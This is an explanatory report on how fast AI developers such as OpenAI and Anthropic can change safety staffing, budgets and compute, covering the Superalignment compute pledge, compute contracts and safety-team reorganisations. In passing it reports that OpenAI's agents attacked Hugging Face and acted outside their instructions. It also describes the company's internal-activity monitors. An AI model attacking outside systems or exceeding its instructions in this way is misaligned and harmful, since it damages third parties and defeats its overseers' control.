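# How quickly AI developers can change their safety staffing, budgets and compute under competition

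## What is safety effort, and what does adjusting it involve?

Safety effort is the staff time, money and computing power that an AI developer spends on finding, preventing and containing harm from its own systems. The most relevant developers here are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the most capable level. They include Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). OpenAI and Anthropic are the best documented. These companies compete for customers, researchers and chips, and each decides how much of its resources to put into safety, within any legal limits.

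A developer may cut safety effort when a rival pulls ahead, or raise it after an accident, and the speed of each change matters as much as its direction. If a company can halve a safety team in a week but needs a year to rebuild it, even a brief bout of competition leaves the team weakened for a year. If it could also rebuild the team in a week, the same bout would do much less damage, and low safety effort today would be less worrying.

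### What the people and the computers do

Safety staff do roughly four kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make a model behave as its developers intend, partly by studying its internal workings. Testers check for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Engineers build safeguards such as filters, monitoring tools and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Security staff protect the trained model from theft and, increasingly, protect the company's own systems from the model.

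OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. The duties included developing threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about), running capability tests and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The thresholds affect release decisions through OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. This is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

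The boundary between safety work and ordinary product work is unclear. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked companies to separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research and to count the technical staff in each team. xAI reported a three-person team that did both kinds of work and a one-person product safety team. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI called the matter confidential. OpenAI said it had multiple teams but gave no number.

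Developers use compute, the processing capacity for training, testing and running models, for three kinds of safety work. The first is research experiments, which a company can postpone without anything visibly breaking. The second is testing before release, which uses compute in bursts as each new model nears completion. The third is monitoring systems during training and use, which adds a compute overhead that grows with the amount of activity. OpenAI describes a setup in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use far more compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the overhead at about 20% during development; OpenAI says it will not pass the cost directly to customers.

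A developer can also become more or less careful without hiring or dismissing anyone, by changing how willing it is to hold back a release. Headcount and compute budgets don't record what it loses by waiting. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, include in responsible development the willingness to delay a release or abandon a project, and say that developing responsibly can mean losing a first-mover advantage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and its new requirements slow the pace of releases.

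### Four ways to change it, and what each costs

Developers can probably change safety effort most quickly through reallocation, which means moving existing staff, money or compute from one use to another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised something similar when the company listed its shares in November 2026, saying in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* that the company would have to direct the talent behind its most capable systems even more towards checking that they are safe.

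Developers can add resources from outside by hiring or buying. This is slower and can be expensive. OpenAI's head of preparedness post, for example, paid up to $555,000 a year plus equity, according to CIOL's *OpenAI seeks head of preparedness as AI risks move center stage*. Developers can cut safety effort by dismissing staff, not replacing people who leave, or taking compute away from projects.

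The remaining way to adjust safety effort is to redefine what counts as safety. A company can rename a team, merge it with a product group, or start counting engineers it did not count before, and its reported effort changes while the work stays the same. The work can also change while the reported effort stays the same. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had moved senior members into other teams. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as replying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. The month before, OpenAI had placed its whole safety department under a vice-president for research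 and safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, OpenAI's chief research officer argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company builds and launches models.

Both descriptions could be true of the same reorganisation. Safety effort has not fallen if the same people keep running the same tests, whatever happens to their team, but it has if product deadlines gradually take up more of their time. A gradual fall like this has no specific date.

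Each of these moves carries an adjustment cost, which is what a firm loses by changing how much of a resource it uses, beyond the price of the resource itself. When a firm hires a researcher, for example, the adjustment cost includes the weeks that colleagues spend interviewing and training the newcomer, but not the salary. Economists often treat such costs as lost output, as Kumbhakar explains. Adjustment costs can delay a firm's response when conditions change, and part of the delay comes from fitting the resource to the firm. In the model of *Internal Adjustment Costs* (2022), companies buy "raw" labour and equipment on the market and then have to tailor them to their own production. Similarly, a newly hired tester is of limited use before learning the company's models and tools.

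Reducing safety effort involves different costs from increasing it, and the two need not be equal. Hamermesh lists severance pay and restrictions on layoffs among the policies that change the cost of adjusting employment. A safety team that shrinks also loses knowledge of past failures, and the company may not notice the loss until it needs that knowledge.

For a long time, economists assumed that the cost of changing staff numbers was symmetric and quadratic, $C = k(\Delta L)^2$, where $\Delta L$ is the change in staff and $k$ is a constant. Hiring ten people at once then costs twice as much as hiring them in two batches of five, so the firm spreads its hiring out. In the simplest version of the model, it closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each period. If that fraction is half per quarter, a team of 50 that needs 60 people would have 55 after one quarter and about 58 after two.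 But Hamermesh and Pfann (1996), in *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand*, reviewed studies of individual firms and concluded that this assumption does worse than the alternatives. One alternative is a lump-sum cost for making any change at all, such as the disruption of a reorganisation. A firm facing that cost does nothing for a while and then makes the whole change at once.

None of this research is about AI developers, but it affects how to interpret their behaviour. If a safety team stays the same size for three quarters after a rival's launch, competition may not affect its staffing, or its employer may be waiting until a change is worth the disruption. A few quarters of headcount data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

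Some resources are probably harder to adjust than others, too. To reassign chips it already controls, a company mostly has to reschedule work. Acquiring more is harder. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will use. Most of those agreements are also noncancelable, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). In the short run, then, a company can't easily raise or lower its total compute, but it can easily change the share that goes to safety. Budgets are harder to change than that share but easier than total compute. A company that has promised most of its spending to suppliers has to find any sudden savings in the rest, which includes salaries and discretionary research.

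### Level and share

Suppose a safety team grows from 50 to 60 people while the company doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The level of effort has risen by 20%, but the share has fallen from 5% to 3%. Keeping the share at 5% would have required 50 new team members instead of 10. A critic could say that the company has let safety slip by 40%, the company could say that its safety team is the largest it has ever had, and both would have the arithmetic right. The share falls whenever effort grows more slowly than the total, so in a fast-growing company it can fall for years without any cuts.

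AI developers grow so fast that absolute and relative measures of safety effort can differ greatly. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to the company's share-sale filing, as reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). A safety team that tripled over those 21 months would have lost at least two fifths of its share of headcount. Revenue in the last quarter of the period was 86 times that of the final quarter of 2024, so almost any team would appear to have shrunk drastically when measured against revenue. By The Indian Express's figures, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%.

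Whether to measure safety effort as an absolute amount or as a share of the company's resources depends on the work. A research problem that only needs solving once takes a certain number of good people, regardless of the company's size. Testing and monitoring grow with the number of models and how much they do, so a falling share for that work is itself a warning sign. The same distinction matters when interpreting pledges. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its compute to one line of safety research applied to the compute it had secured by then, and its total compute later grew far beyond that amount.

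Headcount is becoming a poorer measure of safety effort. Rai reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. This shifts safety work from staff to compute, which would look like a decline in effort if measured by headcount alone.

### Competitive pressure and the other causes

Competitive pressure is the loss of revenue, staff, investment or technical lead that a developer expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals. In the standard account, given by Askell and colleagues, a company funds safety work until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. A race makes speed more valuable, so the company reaches that point sooner and spends less on safety. Its rivals then expect to do worse in the race, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety work.

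Competitive pressure can rise, for example, when a rival releases a better model, which may draw away customers or senior staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes a weak third quarter at Anthropic, in which revenue still grew 45% in three months, partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scarce compute makes the choice between safety and competitiveness harder, because each chip running a safety experiment is unavailable for training or for paying customers.

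An upcoming share sale can also put pressure on a company. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, addii ai vertici e team sciolti* (2026) links OpenAI's reorganisation to preparations for a listing and to a wish to focus on ChatGPT and on competing with Anthropic for business customers. The money raised may later relieve that pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Amodei said the stronger finances strengthened the company's resolve.

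Developers adjust their safety effort in response to incidents, laws and their models' abilities, as well as competition. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It also published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice. When a model's abilities cross a threshold in a safety framework, that triggers new safeguards even if competitors have done nothing new.

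These causes tend to occur together. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a serious incident, a reorganisation of its safety staff, a possible upcoming share sale and a rival whose revenue was growing faster than its own. Any change in its safety effort that summer could have at least four explanations, and we can't tell which is right from the timing alone.

### What the evidence is worth

Securities filings are the best evidence for plain amounts, because investors can sue over false figures. The figures have no official guarantee, however, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, states that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy. Totals also depend on what is counted. Press reports put Anthropic's long-term commitments at $475 billion for compute capacity (The New Republic), up to $807 billion including conditional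 agreements (The Indian Express), and $900.9 billion for purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026).

The text of a filing deserves less trust than its figures, because companies have reasons both to overstate risks and to reassure investors. They list every hazard they can think of, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter calls long lists common. Anthropic's list does include a risk relevant to safety effort, as the company concedes that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time. But companies also want to look like sound investments, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

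Court material varies widely in its strength as evidence. Sworn testimony and internal documents that a judge compels a company to produce are as strong as the figures in filings, and stronger on questions of motive. A complaint is only one side's accusation. For example, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a suit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. So far, the suit is evidence only of what the groups believe.

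Companies' own reports rank next. They contain operational details that outsiders could not supply, but the company chooses which ones to include. An admission against the company's interest deserves more weight than a promise. For example, OpenAI's statement that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference run with tools is more informative than a general assurance that safety comes first. Outside checks have begun, with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) naming four organisations that are to work from inside the company (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). They are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but staffing and budgets are not among the listed subjects.

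Press accounts from insiders are weaker evidence on numbers, though they are often the only evidence of a quiet reallocation. People who talk to reporters may have a grievance or may see only their own part of the company. Several articles repeating one report can also look like independent confirmation. ETV Bharat's article and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both rely on the same Financial Times report, and both were updated on 18 August with OpenAI's denial, so together they amount to one report and one denial.

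Formal models are the weakest evidence of what any company did, because they contain no observations of it. They are useful for working out what follows from certain assumptions, and their bias comes from the choice of those assumptions. Askell and colleagues state openly that they treat companies as driven only by profit, which they do not find plausible, in order to examine a bad case. They also state that they assume being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In such a market, a developer would have less to gain from cutting safety work to get ahead.

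## How quickly can computing power be moved to or from safety work?

A company can reassign chips faster than it can acquire them, so a safety team that needs more compute soon usually has to get it from another team in the same company. How fast that happens depends on who allocates compute and how often they do so.

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described how the company allocates compute on a podcast in May 2026. Anthropic holds daily meetings to divide compute among developing models, speeding up its own employees' work, and serving customers, according to the show notes of Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). In the transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Rao says that each team presents what it would do with the compute and the group then discusses the likely returns. He says Anthropic can change the split "on a relatively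 short time horizon", partly because it spent years building software that lets it use three families of chips interchangeably.

Anthropic also keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. Safety research isn't one of Rao's three uses and presumably comes out of the first two, so the company could meet this minimum without running any safety experiments. Comparing returns may also put safety at a disadvantage. Rao can say that the compute Anthropic gives its own employees would otherwise serve billions of dollars' worth of customers, but it is much harder to put a dollar value on an experiment that might reveal a dangerous flaw.

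Outsiders can't see how much compute safety work gets. Anthropic draws on one pool of compute for everything it does and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The site estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66%. If safety research received 1% of that $5.93 billion, it had about $59 million for the six months, but the filing doesn't show whether its share was 1% or 20%.

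OpenAI has used a more formal timetable. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and that researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, between quarterly meetings. A safety team could therefore gain or lose compute within three months through the normal process, or sooner if executives agreed. OpenAI can also free compute by dropping a product. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company was so short of compute that it had to make cuts, and gave the cancellation of its video generator, Sora, as an example.

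Some chips are harder to move than others. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may lack operational control over the machines behind those sales, in which case they can't turn them over to research. Clusters of mixed chips are also inefficient for training a model on thousands of chips at once, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at each step. Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the brokerage Mirae Asset, says Elon Musk's xAI no longer uses Colossus 1, a data centre it built, for its main training. Machines like these can still answer customers' queries or run many safety tests, but a safety team that gets 5% of a company's chips may have much less than 5% of its useful compute if those chips are the oldest.

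Adding capacity is slow because somebody has to build it. Rao points out that a company can't buy a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered the next week, so Anthropic plans one to two years ahead. Its agreement with Amazon secures up to 5 gigawatts, and Anthropic expected the new chips to arrive in stages. Capacity can arrive sooner if the data centre already exists. Anthropic agreed to rent machines from SpaceX in May 2026, with capacity due to ramp up in May and June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Such deals depend on another company having machines to spare, and Anthropic says short-term compute typically costs more per unit.

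### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

The best-documented attempt to reserve compute for safety is OpenAI's. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

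The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", so nothing it bought later counted. The South China Morning Post left out that phrase when it described the pledge, which made it sound like a fifth of everything OpenAI would secure over the four years.

The schedule was unclear too, even inside the company. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth.

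An example shows how much depended on this. Suppose OpenAI's machines in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If the pledge meant 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, safety would get 5 units a year. If the company's capacity tripled every year, those 5 units would be 5% of its compute in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. The table compares this reading of the pledge with others.

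| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total capacity, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | – |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 units |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units |
| 20% of all capacity, old and new | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units |

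Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have expected 40 times as much compute as someone who took it to mean 20 units. The assumed tripling is plausible for this industry, since Anthropic's spending on compute nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026.

The third row is the least demanding for the company. Seventeen units would have taken 17% of its capacity in the first year but take only 0.6% in the fourth, so a company that expects to grow has a reason to wait. Waiting is worse for safety if the research has to be finished before much more capable models arrive.

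A fixed amount of computing power can still be enough for a research problem that only needs solving once, but it wouldn't be enough for monitoring. The monitoring overhead of about 20% that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is separate from the pledge.

### What the Superalignment team received

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He cited half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

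Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and took him back within days. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work. According to the sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source disagreed about the timing, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If that source is right, losing Sutskever can't be the main explanation. In either case the delay wasn't technical. Ten months is long enough for about three quarterly budgets, and OpenAI could have given the team more compute in any of them.

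Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker report in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

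A reported share of 1% to 2% doesn't prove that OpenAI was breaking its promise. If the team was due 5% of the original capacity each year and the company's total capacity tripled over the first year, the team's share would have fallen from 5% to 1.7% of the total. The reported share is below that declining level for most of the year but roughly matches it by the summer of 2024. It fits even more easily with a schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year. The team had expected much more, but the promise set no annual minimum that it could cite when executives turned down its requests.

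A small percentage can also be a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity that the company later had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023. One percent of that would equal 17,000 H100s, a lot for a team of 25 people. In 2023 and 2024 the company had much less, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one.

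OpenAI disbanded the team before its second year. In May 2024 the company announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would be moved to other jobs. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to him and that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They also described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

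### OpenAI's account of the promise

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it was still keeping its commitment to devote at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a "multi-year period". It said it had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI described Superalignment as its main research bet on superintelligence alignment but said it expected many teams to contribute, and it dedicated the compute to solving that problem, not to the team by name. But the opening paragraph introduced the team and the compute together, as parts of "this effort", so readers naturally connected the two.

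The change from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety" is harder to defend. The announcement said that the new team's work would add to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts this product safety work towards the 20%, it can meet part of the target with compute it would have used anyway. The four years also became "multi-year", which has no end date. Taken literally, the original pledge runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfil it. In September 2026 Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he didn't give a number.

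Much of the case against OpenAI, including the refused requests, the 1% to 2% figure and the old chips, rests on unnamed sources. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which is a good reason to want anonymity but doesn't make them neutral. The New Yorker's four sources may also be among Kahn's six. Leike's complaint about compute is on the record, as is his remark to the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". It seems safe to conclude that the team got far less compute than it had expected, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the literal promise.

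The case also shows that pledging a percentage of compute gives a safety team little protection by itself. OpenAI never had to announce a cut, because the team started with a small allocation and executives could decline to increase it. A pledge of a specific number of chips of a given type each quarter would have been much easier to check.

### Bills that fall due whether or not training runs

A developer can't reinterpret a contract to buy compute the way it can reinterpret a pledge to its own staff. Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus describes deals worth a total of $782 billion to $807 billion, by Tom's Hardware's count. The terms for leaving these deals vary.

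| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
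| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

Under the Google and Amazon deals, Anthropic owes a minimum sum even if it doesn't use the machines. Reuters reported in September, from an earlier confidential prospectus, that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this estimate and the later totals use different definitions.

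Fixed payments make pausing training more expensive. Suppose a month of training uses machines that rent for $1 billion and produces progress worth $1.2 billion to the developer. If the developer can stop paying rent during a month's pause, the pause costs it $0.2 billion, because it loses the progress but saves the rent. If it must pay the rent anyway, the pause costs the full $1.2 billion.

The most flexible of the five deals is with SpaceXAI, the Musk company that now runs the Colossus data centres, but even that one is rigid over a few weeks. The original agreement in May 2026 was for $1.25 billion a month. Later agreements raised this to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026. At that rate, if Anthropic left all the machines idle for two weeks, it would still owe about $1.4 billion. If it gave notice as soon as the contract allowed,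 it would owe about $9.3 billion for the remaining 90 days. SpaceXAI can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose the capacity within three months and would then have to decide which work to cut.

The commitments also make it harder for Anthropic to delay a profitable model, because it needs rapid growth to pay for them. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, enough to cover a little over a year of those payments with no revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford a short pause despite the contracts, but a long one would be very expensive.

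### Where idle machines can go

A pause costs the developer less if it can use the machines for something else, most obviously serving customers. Anthropic describes itself in its prospectus as consistently short of compute, with more demand than it can serve. Brockman made a similar claim about the whole industry in June 2026, predicting in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that there wouldn't be enough compute in the world to meet demand.

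Serving customers also pays well. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve paying customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar spent. Extra capacity would probably earn less than this average, because a company short of compute tends to serve its most valuable customers first. Even so, a developer that stopped training for a few weeks could recover a good part of the cost by selling the capacity. This would work less well in a long pause, since customers leave when a rival's models get better. It would also fail if demand were weak when new machines arrived, and Anthropic warns that hardware may arrive before the revenue it is meant to support.

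Safety work could also use the machines once training has stopped. The developer has already paid for them, so it would give up only the revenue from customers who would otherwise have used them. Testing and monitoring could absorb a lot of compute at short notice because they consist largely of running existing models. A company can run more tests, or check a larger share of its models' activity, without inventing a new method. Research is harder to expand quickly because somebody has to design the experiments first. A team of 25 people with no experiments ready would struggle to make good use of 17,000 extra chips during a two-week pause, but a team with a backlog, as the Superalignment team apparently had, could get a lot done in that time.

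Idle machines that could be used for either customers or safety work will tend to go to customers, unless executives have decided beforehand to reserve some for safety. This is because customers bring in revenue that helps pay for the computing.

Developers may even rent computing power to rivals. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company uses its machines to train its AI model, Grok, and rents capacity at the two Colossus sites to Anthropic, which competes with Grok. A developer that slowed its own training for safety reasons and rented out the spare machines might recover most of the money but also speed up a competitor.

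## How quickly can safety staff be cut, moved or rebuilt?

A company can break up a safety team almost as fast as it can reassign chips. OpenAI has closed or merged several safety teams since 2024, mostly by giving their members new jobs inside the company. How much safety effort it lost depends on how many members left and what the rest worked on next.

### OpenAI's reorganisations, in order

After closing the Superalignment team, which had struggled to get compute, OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had resigned after more than six years, and OpenAI absorbed the team into other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about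 AI and capitalism. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team a month earlier to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had recently closed the team and transferred its seven employees. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left OpenAI that July.

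Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that month. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head, and Mia Glaese took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. A few weeks later, OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team.

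| Team | Created | Closed | Known size | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 25 | Other teams, after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | – | October 2024 | Not public | Other departments, after the leader left |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | By February 2026 | 7 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | 2023 | End of July 2026 (OpenAI disputes this) | Not public | Existing teams, divided by subject |

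The number of teams closed is a poor measure of lost safety effort, because the teams did different work. OpenAI's Superalignment team did technical research on controlling AI systems. Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission, although The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. Closing this seven-person team probably removed little technical safety work. The Preparedness team matters more, because its test results could affect whether OpenAI released a model.

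### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reports that OpenAI shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and assigned biological and cyber risks to separate people in existing teams. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since joining from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

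OpenAI's denial is consistent with dividing the work by subject, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether those people still form a team. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report, and OpenAI hasn't published a member list or headcount that could settle the question.

The change may also have been less new than it seemed. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an earlier head of Preparedness, announced in April 2025 that he had left the post three weeks before to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The Financial Times reported a similar arrangement as new 16 months later. OpenAI may have brought the work back together when it hired Scandinaro and then divided it again, or the team may always have existed partly in name only, in which case OpenAI had less to break up in July 2026 than the headlines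 suggested.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument that the merger gives safety staff an earlier say. A separate team may only see a model shortly before launch, when changes are harder to make, whereas a tester inside the development group can object to a training method before anyone has used it. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman as saying the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Faster development was also part of the reason for the merger. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) that the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

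Critics reply that safety staff who report to a research leader have less power to delay or block a product. That leader is also responsible for keeping research moving quickly, and objections from safety staff make that harder. Dividing the work by subject can also leave nobody responsible for a danger that crosses subjects. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was both a cyberattack and a case of AI agents acting outside their instructions. Jain could cover such gaps because the leaders for each subject report to her, but only if she has the time and the authority to overrule a launch schedule.

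A separate safety department doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen either. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures. OpenAI hadn't yet merged its safety and research organisations, so executives could overrule a warning for the sake of a release date under either structure. The structure probably matters most for objections that never reach executives.

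OpenAI had already argued for integration in May 2024, when it moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Critics doubted that this would protect safety work, as Holmes recounts in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Many safety researchers left over the following months, and a merger can't improve safety work if the people it was meant to integrate leave. Their departures don't show that integration drove them out, because they had other grievances, including over compute and the company's direction.

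### How fast researchers left, and where they went

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known count in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said the company had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by that August. He described a slow and steady exodus during 2024, so OpenAI lost nearly half of the group in roughly eight months, or about five people a quarter.

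Kokotajlo's figures are rough. He decided who counted as AGI safety staff, and he had left OpenAI four months before giving the numbers. OpenAI didn't publish its own count. But Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, and Kokotajlo is an eleventh. If his 30 included all eleven, most of the 14 departures are easy to verify. His count leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI lost half of all its safety staff.

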